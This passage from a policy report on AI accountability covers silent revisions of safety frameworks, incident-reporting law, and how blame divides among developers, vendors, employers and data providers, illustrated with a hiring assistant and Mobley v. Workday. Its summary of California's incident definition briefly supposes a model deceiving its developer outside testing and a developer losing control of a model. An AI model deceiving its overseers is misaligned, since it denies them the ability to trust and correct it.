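For most employers, a contract that requires notice of changes, plus regular reruns of the fixed test, is probably a better use of money than cryptography. The stronger methods make more sense when a provider has a lot to gain from cheating and the cheating would do severe harm.

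### Promises that change without notice

Developers also revise their published safety frameworks. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how many of these changes a reader could find from the developer's own account, such as a list of changes or an announcement. A *silent revision* is a material change that this account doesn't identify.

Zhu collected the public frameworks of 12 developers, only seven of which had published at least two versions that could be compared. The study traced 710 commitments across 12 pairs of consecutive versions. A change counted as material if it affected a commitment's scope, threshold, consequences or required disclosure, who had to act, or how firmly the developer was bound. For example, replacing "will" with "may" would count, but rewording a sentence without changing its force would not.

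For each material change, the study then asked whether a reader of the developer's account would learn that this commitment had changed and in which direction. Some accounts only hinted at the change, for instance by saying that the developer had adjusted its review schedule without saying that reviews would be less frequent. The strict measure counts such hints as silence and the lenient measure doesn't:

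strict rate = (silent + partly announced) / all material changes

lenient rate = silent / all material changes

Four of the 12 pairs were from xAI, which published no account of its changes, so they have no rate. The other eight contained 392 material changes, of which 118 were silent and 134 were partly announced. The strict rate, which counts both groups, is 64%, and the lenient rate, which counts only the silent changes, is 30%.

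| Revision | Material changes | Silent, strict | Silent, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, 1 to February 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% |

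Some of the changes were substantial. OpenAI had promised to keep enabling outside researchers and governments to test its models. The next version left this to OpenAI's discretion, and OpenAI did not mention the change in its 12-item list of changes. Google DeepMind removed the figure "2x" from a threshold for how much a model speeds up AI research, while announcing that it had "sharpened" its definitions. By contrast, Meta disclosed in its list of changes that its response to high-risk models had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

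Across all 12 pairs, 75% of the traced changes (230 of 306) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it out of the framework. This figure excludes 173 new commitments. With them included, just under half of all material changes were of this kind. The study also counted a change as a weakening if it made a commitment stronger in one respect and weaker in another. Without these mixed cases, the share falls to 70%.

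By the strict measure, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. By the lenient measure, the rates were similar, at 33% and 30%. Developers thus seem to describe weakenings more vaguely than strengthenings, but to omit them about as often. Zhu doesn't infer that they meant to hide anything, since the people who write these accounts may just describe the improvements they worked on.

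Anthropic's Claude models did most of the coding, including the first pass through all 710 commitments and the repeat checks. Zhu reviewed the disputed cases, but no other person coded the documents independently. The models agreed well on which changes were material but much less well on whether a change was announced or only partly announced. The strict rate is more dependable than the lenient rate because it moved only from 67% to 64% after Zhu's review, while the lenient rate fell from 53% to about 30%.

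### Justifying changes and listing them

California's SB 53 requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Developers that sign the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice must review their frameworks at least once a year, explain how and why each version changed, and send updates to the AI Office within five business days.

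A developer can explain why it changed a policy without identifying each change. Suppose the hiring vendor raised its limit for false answers from 2% to 3% and stopped using judges from outside the company. It could justify both changes by saying that it had "simplified testing in light of experience". An employer would learn the reason but not that the limit was higher or that the outside judges were gone. If the vendor had to list its changes, it would need a separate entry for each, stating that the change made the policy weaker. The employer could then compare the list with the old and new policies and catch anything the vendor had left out.

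Zhu proposes such a duty for safety frameworks. A *redline*, a copy of the document with every edit marked, would satisfy it. In one Anthropic revision that Zhu traced, the redline showed all five material changes, while the accompanying written summaries did not identify two of them. But a redline also marks every trivial edit, and this one didn't make clear whether those two changes weakened the framework. A redline published with a list labeling each change as strengthening or weakening the framework would be easier to use and to check.

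Such a duty would take little effort to meet, because software can produce a redline automatically. It should also require developers to keep old versions online. Zhu found nine cases in which a developer had replaced a file without giving it a new version number. In one, Meta narrowed its framework so that it no longer covered models that merely matched the most capable ones. An auditor who downloaded only the later file would have had no reason to suspect that the promise had been broader.

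### Reporting incidents

Some failures appear only in use, and the frontier laws require developers to report the worst. In California, a *critical safety incident* includes harm from a catastrophic risk, and injury or death after someone steals a model's weights or a developer loses control of a model. It also includes a model deceiving its developer, outside a test, in a way that raises catastrophic risk. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent threat. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give developers 72 hours.

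In the EU, the Code's safety chapter sets reporting deadlines according to the harm. Developers have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm, such as to someone's health or fundamental rights.

The public will see little of what developers report in California. People can't obtain the reports through public records requests (CalMatters, 2025). The state shares them with legislators and the governor, possibly without details that companies call trade secrets. Starting in 2027, it will also publish its own report on incidents.

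Public databases contain many more cases but less technical detail. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) found 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database in the spring of 2026. The OECD's monitor had 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, which are events that could plausibly have led to harm. The definitions differ, since the AI Incident Database counts alleged harms and near misses as incidents.

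Neither total shows how often AI systems fail, because nobody knows how many times the systems were used. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) notes that incident databases depend on news coverage and voluntary submissions. A chatbot that insults a celebrity is therefore more likely to appear in them than a hiring assistant that misleads a thousand applicants.

It is also hard to link an incident to the version of the model that caused it. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) lists the fields in two databases, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC. Both record the companies allegedly involved, but neither has a field for the model's version. California's official form doesn't require the version either. The law, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, requires the date, the reason the incident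 qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model.

Journalists and users usually can't supply the model version, because the product doesn't display it. Even the vendor may not know exactly which version answered if the developer changed the model without changing its name. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* argues that investigators need the exact versions of the model and the surrounding system, and sometimes access to both under the original conditions. If the developer has since retired the model, investigators can't reproduce the failure.

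The vendor could avoid much of this difficulty by giving each conversation a reference number linked to its version log. If the applicant who had been ill complained eight months later, the vendor could look up the model, system prompt and ranking criteria in use when she asked her question. It could then check whether the claim about false answers was still in force that day and who had made the last change before then.

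## Dividing responsibility among developers, deployers and data providers

The vendor's log can show which company last changed the hiring assistant before the applicant asked her question. But that company isn't necessarily at fault, and another might find it easier to prevent the next failure.

### Why blame scatters

In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described the problem of *many hands*, in which many people build a computer system that harms someone and "it may not be obvious who is to blame". A notorious case was the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Its software contained errors, its designers had left out hardware safety locks used in earlier machines, and its error messages were so cryptic that operators had learned to ignore them.

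Nissenbaum later returned to the problem with three co-authors in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022). They argue that machine learning increases the number of parties involved, because companies now reuse one another's trained models as well as their code. It also makes excuses more plausible. A developer that expects its model to be right 94% of the time can call any particular mistake an expected one. The hiring vendor could say the same about a false answer, since it promised only that at most 2% would be false. Cooper and colleagues nevertheless consider tracing harm through a reused model "an addressable technical challenge, not an insurmountable epistemological barrier". That is probably true if the companies kept the right records.

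Those records now belong to several organisations. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) uses the term *accountability horizon* for the point beyond which a company can't tell who is in its supply chain. A company usually knows the organisations it deals with directly, and perhaps the ones they deal with, but little beyond that. The chain can also change from one request to the next, for example if software sends difficult cases to a different service.

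Cobbe and colleagues conclude that assessing risks is often "difficult if not impossible", because nobody knows enough about both how a system was made and how people use it. This argument is strong for a developer with millions of customers but weaker for a hiring vendor with fifty, which could ask each employer for its job criteria and cut-off. The vendor has much less power to get answers from the developer, because it depends on the developer far more than the developer depends on it.

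Even companies that can see each other's components may not foresee how those components will interact. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a workplace mental health chatbot. An employee types "I'm feeling overwhelmed". The system retrieves the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights and passes them to another company's service, which classifies the case as a crisis. The chatbot's server then sends a crisis plan to a language model, which writes a therapeutic reply. A comment about momentary stress has become a high-priority case with a formal report on file, even though every component worked roughly as its maker intended.

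Neumann and Singh call this a *cascade*. They point out that an audit of the language model alone would miss it, while an audit of the finished chatbot might detect the overreaction without finding its cause. They don't measure how often cascades happen, and their proposed methods for tracing them are still research directions.

### Five rules for dividing duties

One rule assigns each duty to the company that controls the part in question. This avoids punishing companies for things they couldn't change, and it directs repair orders to those who can carry them out. The EU's highest court has taken a similar approach to personal data. According to Cobbe and colleagues, the court holds organisations responsible for the stages of processing they influence, even if they never have access to the data, but generally not for earlier or later stages.

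This rule can fail when control is only nominal. Percy and d'Avila Garcez describe a service in which several chatbots give therapy while one human therapist waits to take over whenever an alert appears. The therapist gets the blame when something goes wrong but has little power to prevent it. A recruiter who has to approve hundreds of automated rejections an hour is in much the same position.

A second rule assigns duties by *knowledge*. A developer that knows its model misreads CVs with career gaps should warn the vendor, even if it has no control over the vendor's product. Warnings take little effort, and often nobody else can give them. But a company could escape this duty by avoiding tests that might reveal problems, so the rule has to cover what a company should have known as well as what it did know.

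Under a third rule, the duty goes to whoever can prevent the harm most *cheaply*. American courts have long compared the cost of a precaution with the loss it would prevent. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, cite a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio. Tugboats commonly lacked one, but the court still found the owner at fault because a radio cost little compared with the lost cargo. A later formula makes the comparison explicit. A company should take a precaution if:

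B < P × L

B is the cost of the precaution, P is how much it reduces the probability of the loss, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the hiring assistant unfairly penalises career gaps, and that this would cost applicants at all fifty employers €400,000 in total. A €20,000 test would catch the fault half the time, so P is 10% and the expected saving is €40,000. This is more than the test costs, so the vendor should run it. If a single employer ran the test only for its own applicants, it would spend the same €20,000 for an average expected saving of €800.

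This is the best of the rules for deciding who should test, but it relies on numbers that are hard to estimate. It also works poorly when two companies have to act together. For example, the vendor can't test an employer's settings until the employer discloses them.

A fourth rule makes companies pay in proportion to how much they *benefit*. Otherwise, a developer could collect a fee for every request while its customers and the public bore the cost of any harm. But profit is a poor guide to who could have prevented a failure. A cloud company might earn more from the hiring assistant than the vendor does, yet have no way of knowing how the assistant ranks people.

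The last rule is *strict liability*, which makes one party pay without anyone proving that it was careless. According to the review site Jotwell, the many hands problem has already led people to argue for strict liability for algorithmic systems. The injured person doesn't have to investigate the supply chain, and the company that pays has a good reason to investigate it and recover the money from whoever caused the harm.

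Strict liability is most attractive when the harm is obvious, as in a nuclear accident. It is harder to apply to hiring, because employers reject most applicants for legitimate reasons, so someone would still have to show that a particular rejection was wrongful. The liable company may also be unable to pay. Kierans and colleagues point out that US law caps liability for a nuclear accident, which helps make compensation quick but does not limit the damage.

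*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* recommends dividing responsibility according to each company's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. This is sensible, but the four criteria could point to four different companies. It would be clearer to assign each duty by a single criterion. The company with control over a fault would have to repair it, the company that knew about it would have to warn others, and the company that could test at the lowest cost would have to test. A rejected job applicant would need to complain only to the employer, which chose the product and rejected her, and the employer could then pursue its suppliers.

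### What each company can claim, prove and pass on

A company should make only those claims that it has the evidence to support.

| Company | Can fairly claim | Should be able to show | Should pass on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data provider | Where the CVs and decisions came from, and what rights it has to sell them | Dated source records, licences, notices given to applicants | To the vendor: missing groups, known biases, limits on use |
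| Developer | How a named version of the model behaves in stated tests | Test records and version history | To the vendor: known failures, limits, notice of updates |
| Vendor | How the assistant performs within a stated range of settings | Tests of the finished product, a training log, archived versions | To the employer: results, tested settings, known failures. To the developer: faults in the model |
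| Employer | How the assistant performed on its own applicants | Applications, outcomes, and past criteria and cut-offs | To the vendor: changed settings and complaints. To applicants: reasons and a way to challenge them |

The developer shouldn't promise that every product built on its model will hire fairly, and the vendor shouldn't say that its CV data is unbiased if it never examined how past employers made their decisions. The vendor should answer for how the components work together, because it assembles them. If an employer chooses settings outside the range the vendor tested, that duty passes to the employer.

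Developers and the companies that build on their models have to share information with each other. *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, from Partnership on AI, recommends that developers give these companies documentation of suitable uses, limitations and ways to reduce risks. It also recommends that developers provide clear channels for feedback from the companies and from users. For example, an employer may be the first to notice that many applicants with career gaps are complaining, but the vendor can't investigate unless someone reports the pattern.

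### What data providers owe

A data provider often knows things about a collection that nobody can reconstruct later. For the old CVs, its *provenance record* should state which employers supplied them, in which years, how each employer made its decisions, and what the provider removed or changed. If one employer recorded everyone who withdrew because of illness as "rejected", for example, a model could learn to mark down similar applicants.

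Dataset licences are often missing or recorded wrongly. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers and legal experts, audited more than 1,800 text datasets in work first published in 2023. It found that more than 70% of licences on popular hosting sites were missing and that error rates exceeded 50%. A vendor that relied on the licence shown on such a site could easily break the creator's terms unknowingly. The data provider should therefore supply the original licence and record any further conditions that came with the material.

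Permission can also change after collection. In a second audit, published in 2024, the group examined C4, a large collection of web text used to train language models. It found that in about a year, websites had fully restricted use of at least 28% of the text from C4's most important and actively maintained sources. A provenance record should therefore give the date the provider collected each item and the permissions in force at the time.

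Permission from an employer isn't the same as consent from its applicants, who sent their CVs to get a job. In the EU, the companies involved need a separate legal basis for using those CVs to train a commercial product. The data provider should be able to show what it or the employer told applicants, and how it removes someone's CV when the law requires it.

People who label data deserve decent conditions, which can also affect the quality of the data. Partnership on AI says that developers should use suppliers that pay labellers more than the local living wage, test instructions for clarity, and let workers opt out of tasks and report problems. It recognises that a developer may be unable to ensure this for an existing open dataset made by others. In the CV collection, the labels are past recruiters' decisions, so the vendor would want to know what criteria the recruiters used and how long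 they spent on each application.

Even perfect records wouldn't let anyone trace every output to a particular item of data. The most direct method is to train the model twice:

influence of an item = result with the item − result without it

Measuring the influence of each CV in a collection of 100,000 by retraining the model without it would mean training the model 100,001 times, once on the full collection and once without each CV. Researchers use approximations that need less computation, but these can be unreliable for large models. Removing a single item can also be misleading. If 5,000 past decisions reflected the same prejudice, removing any one of them would probably make almost no difference, even though together they caused the problem.

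Tracing groups of items is more practical. The vendor could retrain the assistant without the suspect decisions, either once or a few times to allow for randomness in training, and see whether the penalty for career gaps disappeared. Nobody is likely to do this for the developer's original training data, because retraining a leading model costs far too much. It is therefore fair to hold a data provider responsible for the accuracy of its records and for defects it knew about or should have found, but not for everything a model does after learning from its data.

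### How EU law divides responsibility

The AI Act uses "deployer" more narrowly than this report does. In the Act, the hiring vendor is the *provider* of a high-risk system, the employer is its *deployer*, and the developer is the provider of a general-purpose model. The Act gives the company that sold the CVs no separate role and makes the vendor responsible for the quality of the training data.

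The main duties of both the vendor and the employer begin in December 2027. The employer will have to follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the system, and make sure any input data it controls is relevant and representative enough. It will also have to monitor the system and keep any automatic logs it controls for at least six months.

An employer takes on the vendor's duties if it puts its own name on the assistant, substantially modifies it, or turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one. For instance, an employer that instructed a general-purpose chatbot to rank CVs would become the provider of a hiring system. Moving the cut-off within the range the vendor's instructions allow probably wouldn't have this effect.

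The vendor doesn't become responsible for the whole underlying model just because it trained the model further on CVs. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company normally becomes the provider of a modified general-purpose model only if the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The vendor's training would use far less.

Cobbe and colleagues criticised an early draft of the Act because it could make customers responsible for how a model had been built, which they couldn't control, while the developer had no obligations. The final Act partly fixes this by giving developers duties, though they can still avoid some of them by forbidding high-risk uses.

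The AI Act is mainly enforced by regulators, so compensation depends on other laws. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the new Product Liability Directive into national law, and it will apply to products sold after that date. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person can claim against the manufacturer or the maker of a defective component without proving that either was careless, but must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage.

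Under the Directive, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence if the claimant presents a plausible case. If the company refuses, the court will presume that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The company can try to rebut these presumptions, but it can't use a contract to exclude its liability to the injured person.

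These rules cover death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. Discrimination and purely financial loss don't trigger liability by themselves, so losing the chance of a job doesn't give the applicant a claim under these rules. She might have one if the rejection caused a medically recognised psychological injury.

The *AI Liability Directive*, which the Commission proposed in 2022, would have been more useful to her. It would have helped people obtain evidence about high-risk AI and, in some cases, presumed a link between a company's fault and the AI's output. The Commission gave discrimination in recruitment as an example of a case the directive would make easier. But the Commission abandoned the proposal in 2025 and has not replaced it.

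She can still use discrimination law. If she presents facts that suggest discrimination, EU employment law requires the employer to prove that there was none. In a 2012 case, the EU's highest court held that rejected job applicants have no automatic right to see the employer's information, but that refusing to disclose any of it can count against the employer. Her claim would depend partly on whether her illness qualified as a disability.

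The vendor may also have duties under data protection law. In 2023, the same court ruled that a German credit-scoring company was itself making an automated decision when it produced a score that a lender relied on heavily. The hiring vendor would therefore struggle to argue that it only supplies a number, since no recruiter reads applications below the cut-off.

### Mobley v. Workday

American courts are considering a similar argument in Derek Mobley's case against Workday. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency but allowed the claim that it acted as its customers' agent, as JD Supra's *OFCCP Week In Review* (2024) reports. She found it plausible that employers had delegated their traditional role of rejecting and advancing candidates to Workday, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*.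 Her reasoning relied heavily on how much of the decision Workday's software allegedly made. A vendor may therefore face more liability when its customers leave more of the hiring decision to its software.

Several rulings in 2026 have allowed the case to continue. In March, Lin held that the federal law against age discrimination covers job applicants, according to HR Dive. She then let claims under California law proceed because Workday allegedly designs and operates its tools from the state, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. In July, she refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling that allowed claims of age discrimination based on the tools' effects, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

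The June ruling also revived a disability claim by an applicant with asthma who had survived cancer. HR Dive reports that her revised complaint linked her rejections to screening based on medical leave and patterns of treatment and recovery. Her situation closely resembles that of the applicant in the hiring example, but the ruling only allows her to try to prove her claim.

On 10 November, Workday asked Judge Lin not to let the applicants sue as a group. It called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). It said that two companies had built the three disputed features, using different data, and that each customer switches them on and configures them. Workday also asked Lin to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who have joined the age claim.

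This uses the many hands problem as a defence. If Workday's description is accurate, applicants encountered different tools and settings, which may be a good reason to treat some of their claims separately. Those differences wouldn't show that Workday has no responsibility for any of the tools. Separate claims would also be much harder to bring, because each applicant would need evidence about a particular employer's configuration.

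The court has scheduled a hearing on the proposed class action for March 2027, according to Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026) in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*.

### Contracts that shift the risk

Contracts between companies often put the risk on the customer. Cobbe and colleagues describe standard terms that let AI providers change or withdraw a service at will and deny liability for what happens when customers use it. Small customers usually have to accept these terms as they are.

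A limit on damages can leave the vendor with most of the cost of a developer's mistake. Suppose the vendor pays the developer €60,000 a year, and the contract limits the developer's liability to one year's fees. If a fault in the model leads to claims of €400,000 against the vendor, the vendor can recover at most €60,000 from the developer and must cover at least €340,000 itself.

Developers can reasonably argue for some limits on their liability. They can't see or price the risk of every use, and a customer that writes advertisements shouldn't have to pay for the risks of one that screens job applicants. The vendor knows what its product is for and can insure it accordingly. This argument doesn't justify protecting a developer that hid a known fault or changed the model without notice.

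A contract between companies generally doesn't remove an employer's duty to obey discrimination law. Even if the vendor promises to reimburse the employer, a job applicant can still bring a claim against the employer, and the promise is worth little if the vendor goes bankrupt. The employer should also negotiate terms that help establish what happened, such as notice of changes, minimum periods for keeping records, and help with investigations. The vendor should seek the same terms from the developer and the data provider.

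Kierans and colleagues argue that thorough documentation reduces liability for responsible developers because it lets them show that they took reasonable care. But companies may worry that good records will be used against them. After the privilege ruling on Workday's bias tests, which Maatman and colleagues describe, a vendor might conclude that it is safest to let only its lawyers see test results. An employer can avoid this problem by requiring a separate test that the vendor agrees to disclose.

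### Tracing one wrongful rejection

Suppose the applicant who had been ill scored 69, one point below the employer's cut-off. She complains that the assistant rejected her because of her year away from work. Investigators need records from four companies to find the cause.

| Record | Who holds it | What investigators can't establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Her application, score and conversation | Employer and vendor | Whether the year away changed her score, and what the assistant told her |
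| The job criteria and cut-off on that date | Employer | Whether the employer's settings caused the rejection |
| The archived assistant, including its prompts and ranking method | Vendor | How the product treated her at the time |
| The vendor's training log and its copy of the CV data | Vendor | Whether the data or the training method taught the assistant to penalise gaps |
| The source records for the CVs | Data provider | Whether the seller or the vendor should have noticed a bias in past decisions |
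| The model's version history, and access to the original version | Developer | Whether the penalty existed before the vendor adapted the model |
| Earlier test results, warnings and notices of changes | All four | Who knew about the fault, and whether they told anyone |

The investigators first run her application through the archived assistant several times, with and without the career gap. The difference between the average scores is the penalty for the gap. They then replace one part at a time and measure the penalty again. These invented results show how investigators could use the pattern to locate the fault.

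| Source of the fault | Penalty in the product she used | Penalty in the original model with neutral instructions | Penalty after retraining on corrected past decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CV data | 9 points | 0 | 1 |
| Developer's model | 9 points | 9 | 9 |
| Vendor's adaptation | 9 points | 0 | 9 |
| Employer's cut-off | 1 point | 1 | 1 |

The comparison works only if both models' scores cover a similar range. Otherwise, the investigators should compare how many places she loses in the ranking.

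If the fault is in the data, past recruiters probably rejected people with career gaps, and the assistant learned to do the same. The data provider is responsible if it knew about this or should have found it, and did not warn the vendor. If the provider disclosed the problem in its records, most of the responsibility moves to the vendor, which used the data anyway. Without those records, nobody can check the vendor's claim that it had no warning. Either way, the vendor should have found a nine-point penalty when it tested pairs of CVs.

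If the fault is in the developer's model, the vendor still has to explain why it chose that model and why its own tests missed the penalty. The developer shares the responsibility if it promoted the model for ranking applicants, concealed a known fault, or changed the model after the vendor's tests without saying so. If the developer has withdrawn the original version and kept no copy, investigators can't tell the developer's contribution from the vendor's.

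If the fault is in the vendor's adaptation, the vendor is responsible. For example, its ranking method might give extra points for every year of unbroken employment. An investigator with only the finished product could detect the resulting penalty for employment gaps, but would need the training log and the ranking method to rule out the CV data as its source.

**If the fault is in the employer's cut-off,** the assistant takes only one point off for gaps. Suppose the employer had raised the cut-off from 66 to 70 without asking the vendor to test the new setting. The penalty, which made no difference to the applicant before, now decides her result. The employer is responsible for relying on such a small difference outside the tested range. If it didn't record when it changed the cut-off, it could wrongly blame the vendor.

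A rejection may also result from the vendor's and employer's choices combined. Suppose the vendor's ranking method takes off five points for the gap and the employer's requirement for "recent experience" takes off another four. Without the gap, she would score 78. With only the vendor's penalty she would score 73, and with only the employer's she would score 74, so she would pass either way. Together they bring her down to 69, and she is rejected. Each company can truthfully say that its own penalty wouldn't have caused the rejection by itself. The vendor should have tested the combination if its instructions allowed that requirement. If they didn't, the employer should have asked for a test before adding it.

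The false answer needs a separate investigation. The assistant told her that career gaps didn't count, so she had no reason to explain hers in the application. If the employer changed its criteria without telling the vendor, the answer may have been true when the vendor tested it and false when she asked. If the vendor knew about the new criteria but didn't update the assistant, the vendor is responsible. The investigators need the conversation and every company's prompts from that day.

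A job applicant may complain after the records she needs have been deleted. The AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, so if she complained after eight, the employer could already have deleted them. Since October 2025, California has required employers to keep data from automated hiring systems for at least four years, which is much more useful. An employer elsewhere could put the same period in its contract with the vendor. The contract could also say that if either company can't produce a record it agreed to keep, that company pays for any loss the record might have explained.
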